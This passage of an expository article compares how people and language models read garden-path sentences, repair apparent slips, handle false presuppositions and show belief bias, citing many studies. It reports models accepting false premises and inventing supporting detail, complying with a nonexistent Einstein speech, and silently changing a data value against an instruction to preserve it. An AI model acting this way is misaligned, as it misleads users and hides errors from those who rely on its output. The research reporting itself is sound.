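Huang and Ferreira replied that readers could slow down at "himself" without having fully corrected their first reading. A reader might take David's mother as the subject of "grew worried" and still take her to be the person the bank manager telephoned. Each interpretation makes sense alone, but they can't both be right. Ceháková and Chromý suspect that readers differ. In their four Czech experiments, most participants reached a coherent reading that fitted the sentence, some kept several pieces that didn't fit together, and some never reached a coherent reading.

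If people often hold the right and wrong interpretations of a sentence at the same time, their answers to a question about it are a poor guide to how they analysed it, and a model trained to match those answers would also learn the wrong interpretation.

### The same sentences, read by models

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 language models the same questions, covering seven difficult structures, four of them garden paths. Ten people answered each question, for 5,380 answers in total. The models, from OpenAI and the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, were first given a few solved examples that contained none of the difficult structures. The study was released in October 2025 and published at a conference in July 2026.

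Each difficult sentence had an easier counterpart. For example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" was matched with "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". The table shows the share of correct answers for people and for OpenAI's GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. The first four rows show the results for garden-path sentences.

| Difficult sentence | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, easier partner |
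|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3% | 32% | 27% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5% | 45% | 80% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7% | 45% | 53% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7% | 65% | 98% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0% | 83% | 94% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3% | 98% | 95% |
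| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |

(In the second sentence "houses" is the verb: a complex of buildings provides homes for married soldiers. In the fourth, somebody hired the chef.)

People averaged 28.3% over the seven structures. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other three. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that memory explains this pattern, but they have not tested the idea. To understand the sentence about the man, the teacher and the student, a reader has to keep three people in mind until the verbs arrive. This is hard for a person but easy for a model that has every word available. A garden path requires little memory, but the reader has to discard an interpretation.

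At high reasoning effort, GPT-5's overall average rose to 88.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came from garden-path sentences, where it gained between 29 and 55 percentage points on each of the four types. With more reasoning, however, the smallest Qwen model lost between 28 and 51 points on the same types, which suggests that extra reasoning helps only models capable enough to use it.

Larger models were not consistently more accurate. Llama's instruction-trained 11-billion-parameter model averaged 65.7% on the garden-path sentences, while the base 90-billion-parameter model averaged 33.3%. But random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score 50% on average, so a score near that level may not show whether a model understood the sentences.

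What did grow with size was agreement with people about *which* structures are hard. Amouyal and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of structures and d is the difference between a structure's rank for people and its rank for the model. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. The model closest to people was OpenAI's o4-mini. It put the seven structures in the human order except for two swaps between neighbours, so four structures were each one place out. The sum of d² is therefore 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/336, or about 0.93.

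That looks very human-like, but the measure ignores how high the scores are. People's averages ranged from 13% to 42%, and o4-mini's from 28% to 99%. On sentences like the one about the banker and the barber, people got 37% right and o4-mini got nearly all of them right. The order of difficulty can therefore be almost the same for a model as for people, even when the model makes far fewer mistakes.

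The only closed commercial models in the study were OpenAI's, and the newest, GPT-5, dates from 2025. The scores apply to that generation of models and shouldn't be used to judge today's.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The human scores are suspiciously low. "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" is not especially difficult, yet people did worse than chance when asked whether the barber climbed the mountain. The conditions probably explain much of this. Participants saw each word for 400 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond blank screen, and could not go back. They had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. Each person did two practice items and one real one, for 30 pence. So the 28.3% is the score of hurried readers who could not reread, while the models were given the whole sentence.

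The scoring is a bigger problem. The only answer counted as correct for "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "no", but the grammar leaves the matter open. The man hunted something, and it may well have been the deer. Another test sentence is "While the skipper sailed the boat veered off course". If its question follows the same pattern, a reader has to answer that the skipper did not sail the boat, which is implausible.

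The easier partner sentences help separate this kind of inference from a real garden-path mistake. Reversing the clauses removes the garden path, but people still got only 19.1% right, compared with 13.3% on the difficult version. The garden path lowered their score by about six points, so most of their "errors" must have another cause. GPT-5 did slightly better on the garden path (32%) than on its partner (27%), so its low score on this type is not evidence that it kept a wrong analysis.

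The sentences about the complex and the chef are much better evidence. GPT-5 got 80% and 98% right when the wording was clear, but only 45% and 65% when it was misleading, so the opening of the sentence did lead the model to a wrong answer, as it does with people. "The policeman saw the lights were off" is somewhere in between. GPT-5 got only 53% right on the clearly worded version, perhaps because a policeman who can see that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights.

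The answer the evidence supports depends on the question, as it did with the document that named London as the capital of France. The sentence does not state that the man hunted the deer, but "yes" is a reasonable answer if someone asks whether he probably did. A good reader who could answer in full would give both answers, but the test does not allow it.

GPT-5's improvement at high effort is also hard to interpret, because with more time to reason the model may recognise a linguistics test. Some of the test sentences, including the one about the man and the deer, match ones that Christianson and colleagues used in 2001, and were probably in its training data along with the expected answers. However, the results don't seem to depend entirely on yes-or-no questions. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, had models paraphrase garden-path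 sentences and generate pictures of them, and found the same pattern as with the questions.

"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" raises a different difficulty. An injury "too trivial to be ignored" would be so trivial that nobody could ignore it, which is an odd idea. Literally, the sentence means that no head injury is like this, so people can ignore all of them. Most people take it to mean that no head injury should be ignored. Only 28% of human answers matched the literal meaning, compared with 83% of GPT-5's and 32% of the older GPT-4o's.

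GPT-5 therefore scored far better than people by the grammatical standard. But the writer of such a sentence almost certainly meant that head injuries need attention, and a user who took GPT-5's literal answer as advice could come to harm. People who misread the sentence get the intended message, whether through carelessness or through noisy-channel inference, which means working out what a speaker meant by allowing for likely slips. The grammatical standard is the wrong one to apply when the user has just hit their head.

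### Reading while doing sums

Good-enough processing implies that readers should rely more on shortcuts when they have less attention to spare. Emura and Sugawara tested this by having people and models read absurd sentences while solving sums. A model received something like "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", then had to add the numbers and answer whether the bartender blended the cocktail.

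Jumbled text like this might confuse a model even if it didn't have to solve the sums. Emura and Sugawara therefore added a condition in which the models saw the same text but could ignore the arithmetic. In four of six sentence types, GPT-4o did worse on absurd sentences when it had to solve the sums than when it could ignore them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did about equally badly either way, so the jumbled text itself seems to have caused most of their errors.

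The models that did respond to the extra work made mistakes much like those of Ferreira's students. They had particular trouble with passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", and with sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", where a small word such as "by" or "to" determines who did what. They seem to have relied on the order of the nouns and on what usually happens. All seven models also tended to answer "no" when asked whether something absurd had happened, even though it had according to the sentence.

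So some models can show a human weakness when given an unrelated task at the same time. The weakness may not have the same cause, since the extra task uses up a person's attention but makes a model's text messier. Models have no reason to imitate this weakness, because a model reading a contract doesn't need to do sums at the same time. The practical lesson is to keep irrelevant material out of the text where possible.

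### Going back to reread

In most of the experiments with people described so far, participants could not reread or were told not to, though readers normally can. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 368 people whole sentences on a screen and tracked their eyes as they read. One sentence was "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". At "was", readers have to give up the idea that the hiker came across a dog.

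The researchers tested how much of the difficulty surprise could explain. They converted 409 sets of word probabilities from language models, including GPT-2 and other small research models, to *surprisal* (the less probable the word, the higher its surprisal). They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much extra time readers spend per unit of surprisal, then used that estimate to predict the extra reading time in the garden-path sentences.

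The models' predictions were good when readers kept moving forward but failed when readers went back. People spent 17 milliseconds longer on the critical word of a garden-path sentence than on the same word in a clear one, and GPT-2's probabilities predicted a difference of 12. In garden-path sentences, people were also 92% more likely to jump back from the critical word and 102% more likely to jump back from the next one, but the largest increases any model predicted were 8% and 21%. Readers who jumped back from that next word spent 584 milliseconds more on it and the earlier words before moving on, while the models predicted at most 29.

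Better language models did not close the gap, and larger ones with more training predicted even smaller effects. Slight overconfidence in the models probably doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers estimate that surprisal could explain the rereading only if the critical word were about 34 bits more surprising in the garden-path version, or some 17 billion times less probable. The highest surprisal they found for any word in the difficult sentences was 25 bits. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model whose surprisal can account for these effects, so a failure across 409 sets of probabilities doesn't show that no model could succeed.

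Timkey and colleagues think that readers go back because they have detected an error and are trying to fix it. A preprint of the study, *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing*, adds that rereaders aim for the words most useful for correcting the structure. Ferreira and Patson describe something similar with the ungrammatical sentence "While Katie fixed the car hit a fire hydrant". Readers looked back at "fixed" and "the car", where the problem is, but still judged such sentences grammatical about a third of the time.

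### Which part of human reading to match

Human readers' first guess is worth matching, and language models already seem to match it. Before "played" appears, "Anna dressed the baby" is the likelier reading, and a reader who waited until the full stop to choose a reading would be slow and no more accurate. Under the normative standard, a reader may make a reasonable guess that turns out wrong, but must drop it once "played" has ruled it out.

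People are a poor standard here, because many of them confidently keep believing that Anna dressed the baby. Their habit of going back is more useful. A language model has no reason to copy the eye movements, but when a later word rules out its first reading, it should check everything that depended on that reading, including how it understood "dressed". GPT-5's large gains from extra reasoning suggest that a capable model can do this when it has the chance, although doubts about the scoring and the familiar sentences make the size of the gain uncertain. A developer could also test for it directly by asking what Anna did as well as what the baby did.

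A model should misread as people do in one job, which is simulating a human user. The US National Science Foundation, which helped to fund the eye-tracking study, describes this job in *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*. Developers may use one AI system to play a user and test another system's instructions, for example on how to put up a shelf. If the instructions don't make clear whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud, a human user may get it wrong. A simulated user that always recovers the intended meaning would report no problem, and the developers would release the instructions unchanged.

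## Sentences and questions that seem to contain a mistake: repair it, take it literally or point it out

A garden-path sentence is correct, but the reader misreads it at first. In other sentences, the writer seems to have made the mistake. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that a candle received a daughter, but many readers take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. Their reading is wrong by the grammatical standard, but it is probably what the writer meant.

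### When a repair is the better reading

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, start from the fact that people misspeak, mistype and mishear, so the words that reach a reader may not be the ones the writer intended. They treat understanding as noisy-channel inference, in which an ideal reader judges each possible message by this formula:

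$$P(s_i \mid s_p) \propto P(s_i) \times P(s_i \to s_p)$$

Here s_p is the sentence the reader perceives and s_i is a sentence the writer may have intended. P(s_i) is how likely anyone is to want to say s_i, and P(s_i → s_p) is the probability that s_i turns into s_p before it reaches the reader. This is Bayes' rule again, with intended sentences as the hypotheses.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose people are 10,000 times likelier to want to say that a mother gave a candle to her daughter than that she gave her daughter to a candle. Suppose also that writers accidentally drop the word "to" once in 1,000 such sentences. A writer who really meant the absurd message would nearly always produce exactly these words, so that probability is about 1. The odds in favour of the repair are then

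$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1/1{,}000}{1} = 10$$

or 10 to 1. Now suppose the text comes from a much more careful source, which drops "to" only once in 100,000 sentences. The odds become 10,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 to 10, and the literal reading wins. The words are the same in both cases, and so is everything the reader knows about mothers and candles. What looks like a misreading can therefore be the warranted reading, depending on where the text came from. A test that scores every literal answer as correct ignores this.

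The number of slips matters too. "The ball kicked the girl" makes sense only if the writer left out both "was" and "by". If each omission happens independently in 1 of every 1,000 sentences, both happen together in 1 of every million, and the literal reading is 100 times as likely as the repaired one.

### People repair more when the source seems careless

Gibson and his co-authors tested whether people behave roughly like this. They wrote absurd sentences in five pairs of constructions and followed each with a question such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" A reader who answers "no" for the candle sentence has taken the sentence literally. The results below are from Gibson's 2016 lecture, *Language processing over a noisy channel*.

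| Absurd sentences | Literal answers |
|---|---|
| Two changes away from a sensible sentence | 93.4% |
| One change away | 56.1% |
| One change away: a word seems to be missing | 46.0% |
| One change away: a word seems to have crept in | 66.1% |
| One change away, among many sentences with errors | 42.7% |
| One change away, among more absurd sentences | 72.6% |

The formula predicts the direction of all these differences. People repaired "gave the candle the daughter" (a missing "to") more readily than "gave the daughter to the candle" (an extra "to"). This makes sense because a writer can drop "to" by skipping it, whereas an accidental insertion has to be "to" rather than any other word that might have slipped in.

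For the fifth row, the researchers added, removed or swapped words in 30 of the 60 harmless sentences around the test sentences. Readers then trusted the wording less. For the last row, they raised the share of absurd sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen. Readers apparently concluded that the writer was saying absurd things on purpose. But the sessions with more absurd sentences were also longer and had different participants. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, controlled for both differences and still found more literal readings.

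Listeners also take account of who is speaking. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, had two speakers record the absurd sentences with and without a strong foreign accent, then analysed answers from 840 listeners. The accent raised the share of repairs by about 20 percentage points for sentences like the one about the candle, but made no significant difference for sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", which need two changes. Other people who transcribed the recordings rarely added the missing word, so the listeners hadn't simply misheard.

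People also learn what kind of mistake to expect. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) describe an experiment by Ryskin and colleagues in which readers corrected sentences that supposedly came from transcripts of someone's speech. Readers who had seen this speaker swap words, as in "in the time of nick", were more likely than other readers to correct "the oven cleaned the grandmother" by reversing the two nouns.

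According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some researchers think these repairs result from the task and don't happen during reading, as with passives like "The dog was bitten by the man". Gibson reports a result from brain recordings that doesn't depend on a question about the odd sentence. Twenty-four people read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote". The word "antidote" produced a brain response that researchers often associate with repair, but "hearse" in the same position did not, probably because "antidote" is close to "anecdote", while no sensible word is close to "hearse".

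### Language models and the candle

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first version of ChatGPT, from December 2022, sentences of both kinds, a thousand times each. ChatGPT repaired 92% of those with a missing "to" and 56% of those with an extra one. People in the 2013 experiments repaired about 54% and 34%, although those averages cover several constructions. Like people, ChatGPT repaired missing words more often than extra ones, but it repaired far more of both than people did.

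More recent models often read sentences literally, as o3-mini and o4-mini did nearly 100% of the time in tests by Emura and Sugawara. However, they counted a repair as an error and had first excluded any construction on which a model scored below 80%. This removed sentences built like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" for all seven models. The filter makes sense if the aim is to study the effect of doing sums, but it removed the sentences that people repair most readily.

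These tests give a model little idea of where the sentence came from, so neither 92% nor 100% is good or bad in itself. A better test would put the same sentence into a hurried message full of typos and into a proofread report, and check that the model repairs it more often in the message. People pass a test of this kind, and a model should be human-like in this respect.

### Repairing a sentence, or just not noticing

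Good-enough processing is a less flattering explanation of the same answers. A reader who sees "mother", "gave", "candle" and "daughter" can guess the event without taking in the grammar. They get the right meaning by luck, and would wrongly take the same meaning from a legal document in which the odd wording was deliberate.

Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, tried to separate deliberate repair from superficial reading by asking people whether they understood a sentence and, at the same time, whether it was correct. People who deliberately repair a sentence should answer "get it, incorrect", while people who read superficially should answer "get it, correct". A third type, the pedant, takes the words literally and may reject them as nonsense. Across 355 participants and six kinds of faulty sentence, "get it, incorrect" was more common than "get it, correct" for every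 kind but one. The exception was "No test is too difficult to fail", which has the same structure as the sentence about head injuries. Over 75% of responses to it were "get it, correct".

Paape then fitted a model in which the three processes race and the first to finish determines the answer. He concluded that the processes compete within each reader, so the same person can be an "inferencer" with one sentence and a "slacker" with the next. He warned participants to expect mistakes, so they probably made deliberate repairs more often than people do in ordinary reading.

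A stranger case is the comparative illusion, "More people have been to Russia than I have". Most people accept this at first but then can't explain it. The first half refers to a number of people, but "I have" provides no number to compare it with. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) argue that people accept such sentences because they closely resemble sensible ones. They had 494 people rate how natural various versions sounded. Versions ending "than I have" were rated about as natural as correct sentences, while versions ending "than the teacher has" were rated much less natural than their correct counterparts.

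Another 199 people edited the faulty sentences, changing as little as possible. About 80% of their corrections made sense, and at least half moved or replaced "more" so that the sentence compared how *often* people had done something. Sentences that needed fewer changes had ratings closer to those of correct sentences (a correlation of 0.49). Zhang and colleagues used these edits and probabilities from language models to estimate the terms of the noisy-channel formula. The result helped predict the ratings even after the researchers controlled for other influences.

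This is decent evidence that people's acceptance follows the formula, but it doesn't rule out superficial reading. Zhang and colleagues reply to Paape that the two theories can both be true. Noisy-channel theory describes which interpretation a reader should reach, and doesn't specify whether the reader is aware of correcting anything. Good-enough processing describes the mental steps, and people might use a shortcut to approximate the formula.

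That may well be right as psychology, but a developer still needs to know whether a model would stop making repairs when the source was reliable, and whether it could report the repairs it made. Comparative illusions show why reporting matters. One common repair, "more people than just me", implies that the speaker has been to Russia, while another, "but I haven't", implies the opposite. If the user needs to know whether the speaker has been there, a model should ask.

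Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested four early models, from BERT to GPT-3, on such sentences. No model was consistently fooled the way people are or consistently recognised the faults. They ask whether a model should follow the ideal grammar or copy human error. When a sentence probably contains a slip, a better aim than either is to work out what the writer meant and recognise that it differs from what they wrote.

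### Moses, Snoopy and the errors people miss

In the cases so far, the wording is odd but the writer's beliefs are probably correct. A sentence can also be well worded but contain a factual mistake. The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, following Erickson and Mattson (1981).

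The illusion is stronger when the wrong word is close to the right one. In an example from Cai and colleagues, people are less likely to object to a question that calls Snoopy, the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*, a cat than to one that calls him a mouse. An early version of ChatGPT reported only 13% of the close substitutes and 17% of the more distant ones, although it was instructed to look for such errors.

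The questioner clearly has the story of the ark in mind. They may have said "Moses" while thinking of Noah, or they may believe that Moses built the ark. Wu and Cai distinguish between how reliably a speaker's words match their intended message and how knowledgeable the speaker is. Silently repairing the question and answering "two" gives the questioner everything they wanted if they misspoke, but leaves them as misinformed as before if they hold the false belief. "Two, though it was Noah" works in both cases and adds only four words.

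### Going along with what a speaker takes for granted

A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) explain that presuppositions remain when a sentence becomes a question or a negative. "Did the audience applaud after the minister's speech?" and "The audience did not applaud after the minister's speech" both take it for granted that the minister gave a speech. Answering "no" to the question therefore doesn't deny that the minister gave one.

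Listeners usually accept what a speaker takes for granted, which linguists call *accommodation*. If a colleague says "I have to take my dog to the vet", most people conclude that the colleague has a dog. They would hesitate over "I have to take my penguin to the vet", because few people own penguins. Accommodation is normally cooperative and reasonable, since demanding proof would be tiresome and people rarely make up a pet. It goes wrong mainly when a premise is false but plausible.

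*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. In tests on 500 sound and 500 unsound questions, measures of five models' confidence in their answers were hardly better than chance at telling the two apart. Asking models directly about the premises helped little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave the premises of sound questions an average score of 0.93 and those of unsound questions 0.84.

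Making a model check every premise can do more harm than good if it checks them poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model catches 90% of false premises and wrongly objects to 10% of true ones. If a quarter of 1,000 questions have false premises, it makes 225 justified objections and 75 unjustified ones. If only 50 do, it makes 45 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones, so most of its objections are wrong. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) criticises existing tests because many contain far more false premises than real conversations do, and because researchers often don't check how a method performs on ordinary questions. Weak premise-checking turns out to make models worse at answering them.

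### False premises that models go along with

Sieker and colleagues chose premises they expected people to reject outright. They wrote 1,104 German questions about politicians appearing at a rival party's conference, and asked three models each question three times. One asks whether the far-right AfD resented that its leader had held a language course at the centre-right CDU's conference. Llama-3-8B replied that the party had taken it badly and that some members had criticised it.

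| Model | Rejected the premise | Went along with it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

These are old models, and two of them are small. People may also do worse than the researchers expected. A reader who didn't know which party a politician belonged to would have no reason to object, and the Moses illusion suggests that some who did know would miss the mistake. Still, Llama's invented reaction from party members is a worse error than answering "two" in the Moses illusion, which at least gives a correct fact about the ark. The same risk is more serious with health questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models agreed with false health claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

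Newer models are much better at correcting a false claim when it is presented alone, but they are less reliable when it is part of a task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, presenting each one both alone and within an ordinary task, such as a request from a graduate student writing a thesis. In one example, the user asks for the main points of Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they were presented alone, but only 10.0% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most resistant model, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%.

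Two details of the method make these figures look worse than they would in everyday use. The tasks included an instruction discouraging unsolicited commentary, so the models were partly doing as the user asked. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise, and a model typically complied within one to four attempts. The rates therefore seem to count a premise as uncorrected if a model complied with even one version.

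Even so, a request to leave out commentary shouldn't rule out a warning that the speech a user is about to cite doesn't exist. A user who doesn't want remarks on their prose style would still want to know that. A good human assistant would mention it, and the models evidently knew enough to do so.

Chen and colleagues go further and claim that the model registers the error while it complies. They compared Qwen3.5-9B's internal processing across 134 pairs of prompts. The numbers representing the false claim were almost identical with and without the task, and the model gave the claim's words about the same probabilities. This shows that the task didn't stop the model from processing the claim. It is weaker evidence that the model recognised the claim as *false* at that moment, because the same words should produce similar numbers anyway.

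Adding an instruction to check facts got Qwen3.5-9B to correct 20.5% of the false premises it had let through, but did nothing for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues got better results by calculating the average difference between Qwen's internal state when correcting and when complying, then adding this difference to its state while it wrote. This raised the correction rate to 58.2%, but lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%. The correction test contained only false premises, so it can't show whether the altered model would also start "correcting" true ones.

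### Writing up data that contradict a model's stored knowledge

Users sometimes want a model to go along with false information. A program that turns a database into sentences, for example, should report what is in the database. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on this task in September 2026. The study took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made false versions by swapping in other names, dates and places. The models had to write up each set of facts in a sentence or two, in four languages.

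False data caused hardly any more errors than true data, although the researchers had expected many more. On a scale of 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data, the false versions scored 0.049 points lower than the true ones. (The gap was 0.177 with another AI judge, but its scores agreed less well with human ratings.) Small models often couldn't tell true data from false, which would explain why they were about as faithful to both. But large models also remained faithful to data they had themselves classified as false, scoring 4.92 on average.

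In one exception, Llama 4 Scout was instructed to preserve every value exactly, but when the data placed the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, it wrote 1620, the correct year. The correction might help a historian, but it would hide the error from anyone using the sentences to check the database. The right output would keep 2013 and include a separate note that the year looks wrong.

The models that wrote up false data and the models that summarised Einstein's imaginary speech did much the same thing, but readers will take the two texts differently. They will read a sentence generated from a record as a report of what the record contains, whereas they will take a summary of a speech to mean that the speech took place. Readers don't benefit in either case if the model changes or accepts the content without telling them.

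### A message, a contract and a transcript

The noisy-channel formula gives the probability that a writer meant something other than what they wrote. The right response depends on that probability and on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If the odds favor a repair by 10 to 1, the repair will be wrong about 9% of the time. Repairing silently then makes sense if a wrong repair is less than about 11 times as bad as interrupting the user. The recommendations below apply this reasoning to three kinds of text.

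Casual messages contain many slips, and most are harmless. If a friend writes "Can you give the keys the neighbour?", a model should read it as "to the neighbour" and not mention it. Pointing out the missing word would irritate the friend and tell them nothing useful. But if a slip has more than one likely repair, the model should ask which one the friend means, for example when they suggest meeting on "Thursday the 12th" and the 12th is a Friday.

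Odd wording in a contract is more likely to be deliberate, because several people have usually read it carefully. Suppose a supplier's contract states that it "shall be liable for indirect losses", when such contracts normally have "shall not be liable". Only one word would have to be missing, so the formula might even favour the repair. But the customer may have negotiated that clause, and the parties signed the words as they stand. A model that summarises the contract should therefore follow the example of a pedant rather than the average reader, by keeping the literal meaning and pointing out that a "not" may be missing.

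A mistake in a transcript may be the speaker's or the typist's. Gibson gives the example of "thirty thousand pigs in a river", which sounds much like "thirty sows and pigs in a river". A model with access to the recording should check it. If the typist misheard, the repair restores what the speaker said. If the speaker did say "thousand", the transcript should keep it, because its purpose is to record the speaker's words. Without the recording, either is possible, so the model should leave the text alone and add the note "possibly 'sows and'" beside it.

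## Arguments with believable conclusions: logic against prior belief

After working out what a writer meant, a reader may still have to judge the writer's reasoning. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion if at least one of its premises is false, and an invalid argument can have a true conclusion.

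The same two premises can illustrate both. Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive, and also that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Here are two conclusions someone might draw:

- *Some cigarettes are not addictive.* This is hard to believe, but it follows. Take any of the inexpensive cigarettes. Since nothing addictive is inexpensive, that cigarette can't be addictive.
- *Some addictive things are not cigarettes.* This is obviously true, but it doesn't follow. Imagine a world where expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes are not addictive. Both premises are true in that world, and the conclusion is false.

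Many people reject the first conclusion, and most accept the second. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

### What people do when logic and belief disagree

The cigarette example comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave 24 students short passages on subjects such as police dogs and smoking, with the two premises placed among other sentences. Each passage came with a question that began "If the above passage is true, does it follow that". Two further experiments used 64 and 32 students. These are the shares of conclusions that the students accepted:

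| Argument | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

A perfectly logical reader would accept every conclusion in the top two rows and none in the bottom two. The students in the first experiment accepted believable conclusions equally often whether the arguments were valid or invalid. Validity affected their answers mainly when the conclusion was unbelievable.

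In the second experiment, a group who saw only the premises gave similar answers, so the passages did not cause the bias. The bias also remained in the third experiment, where the instructions said twice to answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed from the statements given, which suggests that the students had not simply misunderstood the task.

Evans and colleagues suggested two explanations for why the bias was stronger for invalid arguments. The premises of these arguments don't contradict the conclusion, so people may feel free to go with what they believe. Alternatively, the materials may have been unbalanced, since other students had rated the "unbelievable" conclusions only about one point below the middle of a seven-point scale, and the believable ones close to the top. The study gave little support to a third explanation, that people accept conclusions they agree with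 and check only the others. When students thought aloud, the share who talked about the conclusion without mentioning a premise was 43% for believable conclusions and 38% for unbelievable ones, a difference too small to explain the results.

Students who mentioned a premise before the conclusion sided with belief on 30% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 70% for those who mentioned only the conclusion. Evans and colleagues point out that what students said was partly after-the-fact justification, but the difference suggests that starting from the premises helps people follow the logic.

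### The first comparisons with language models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022, final version 2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and models the same newly written problems. The models included Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded. A *content effect* is any influence of a problem's subject matter on how well someone reasons about it, and belief bias is one kind.

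People and models both did well on easy problems, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", and the content did not significantly affect their accuracy. On arguments like the one about cigarettes, both were much more likely to answer "valid" when the conclusion was believable.

The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, people should turn over the D and the 7, but many choose the D and the 3. They do better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Lampinen and colleagues found that both people and models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the advantage was not statistically clear for two of the five models.

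They offer two explanations for the resemblance. Models may copy bad inferences from the human text they learn from. Or people and models may develop the same habit separately, because most of the situations people encounter and most of the text that models predict are believable. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) studied errors that come from an argument's form rather than its content. They chose terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, to limit the influence of prior belief. On the 27 pairs of premises that support a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. Larger models solved several problems that most people get wrong.

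But the models also shared some human mistakes. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, people overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists. Assuming there are some bakers, the premises actually imply that some chemists are not artists, and only 3% of people's answers were right. Larger PaLM 2 models were somewhat more prone to such confident errors than smaller ones. On the other 37 pairs of premises, where the right answer is "nothing follows", the models scored close to zero because they hardly ever gave that answer. The claim that they reasoned better than people therefore applies to fewer than half of the problems.

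Eisape and colleagues expect accuracy to matter more than human-likeness for most applications, except in cognitive modelling, where researchers build a model to understand how people reason. Such a model would have to make the mistake about the artists, as would a model that plays a human user in a test, but an assistant checking somebody's argument should avoid it.

### How much of the bias remains

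To compare people with models, it helps to have a measure that a general habit of answering "valid" or "invalid" can't distort. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{VB} - A_{VU}) + (A_{IU} - A_{IB})\big]$$

where A is the share of correct answers and the letters stand for valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. A reader who ignores belief scores 0, and so does one who answers "invalid" to everything. For the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, the formula gives ½[(92 − 46) + (92 − 8)], or 65 points. The other two come to about 39 and 50.

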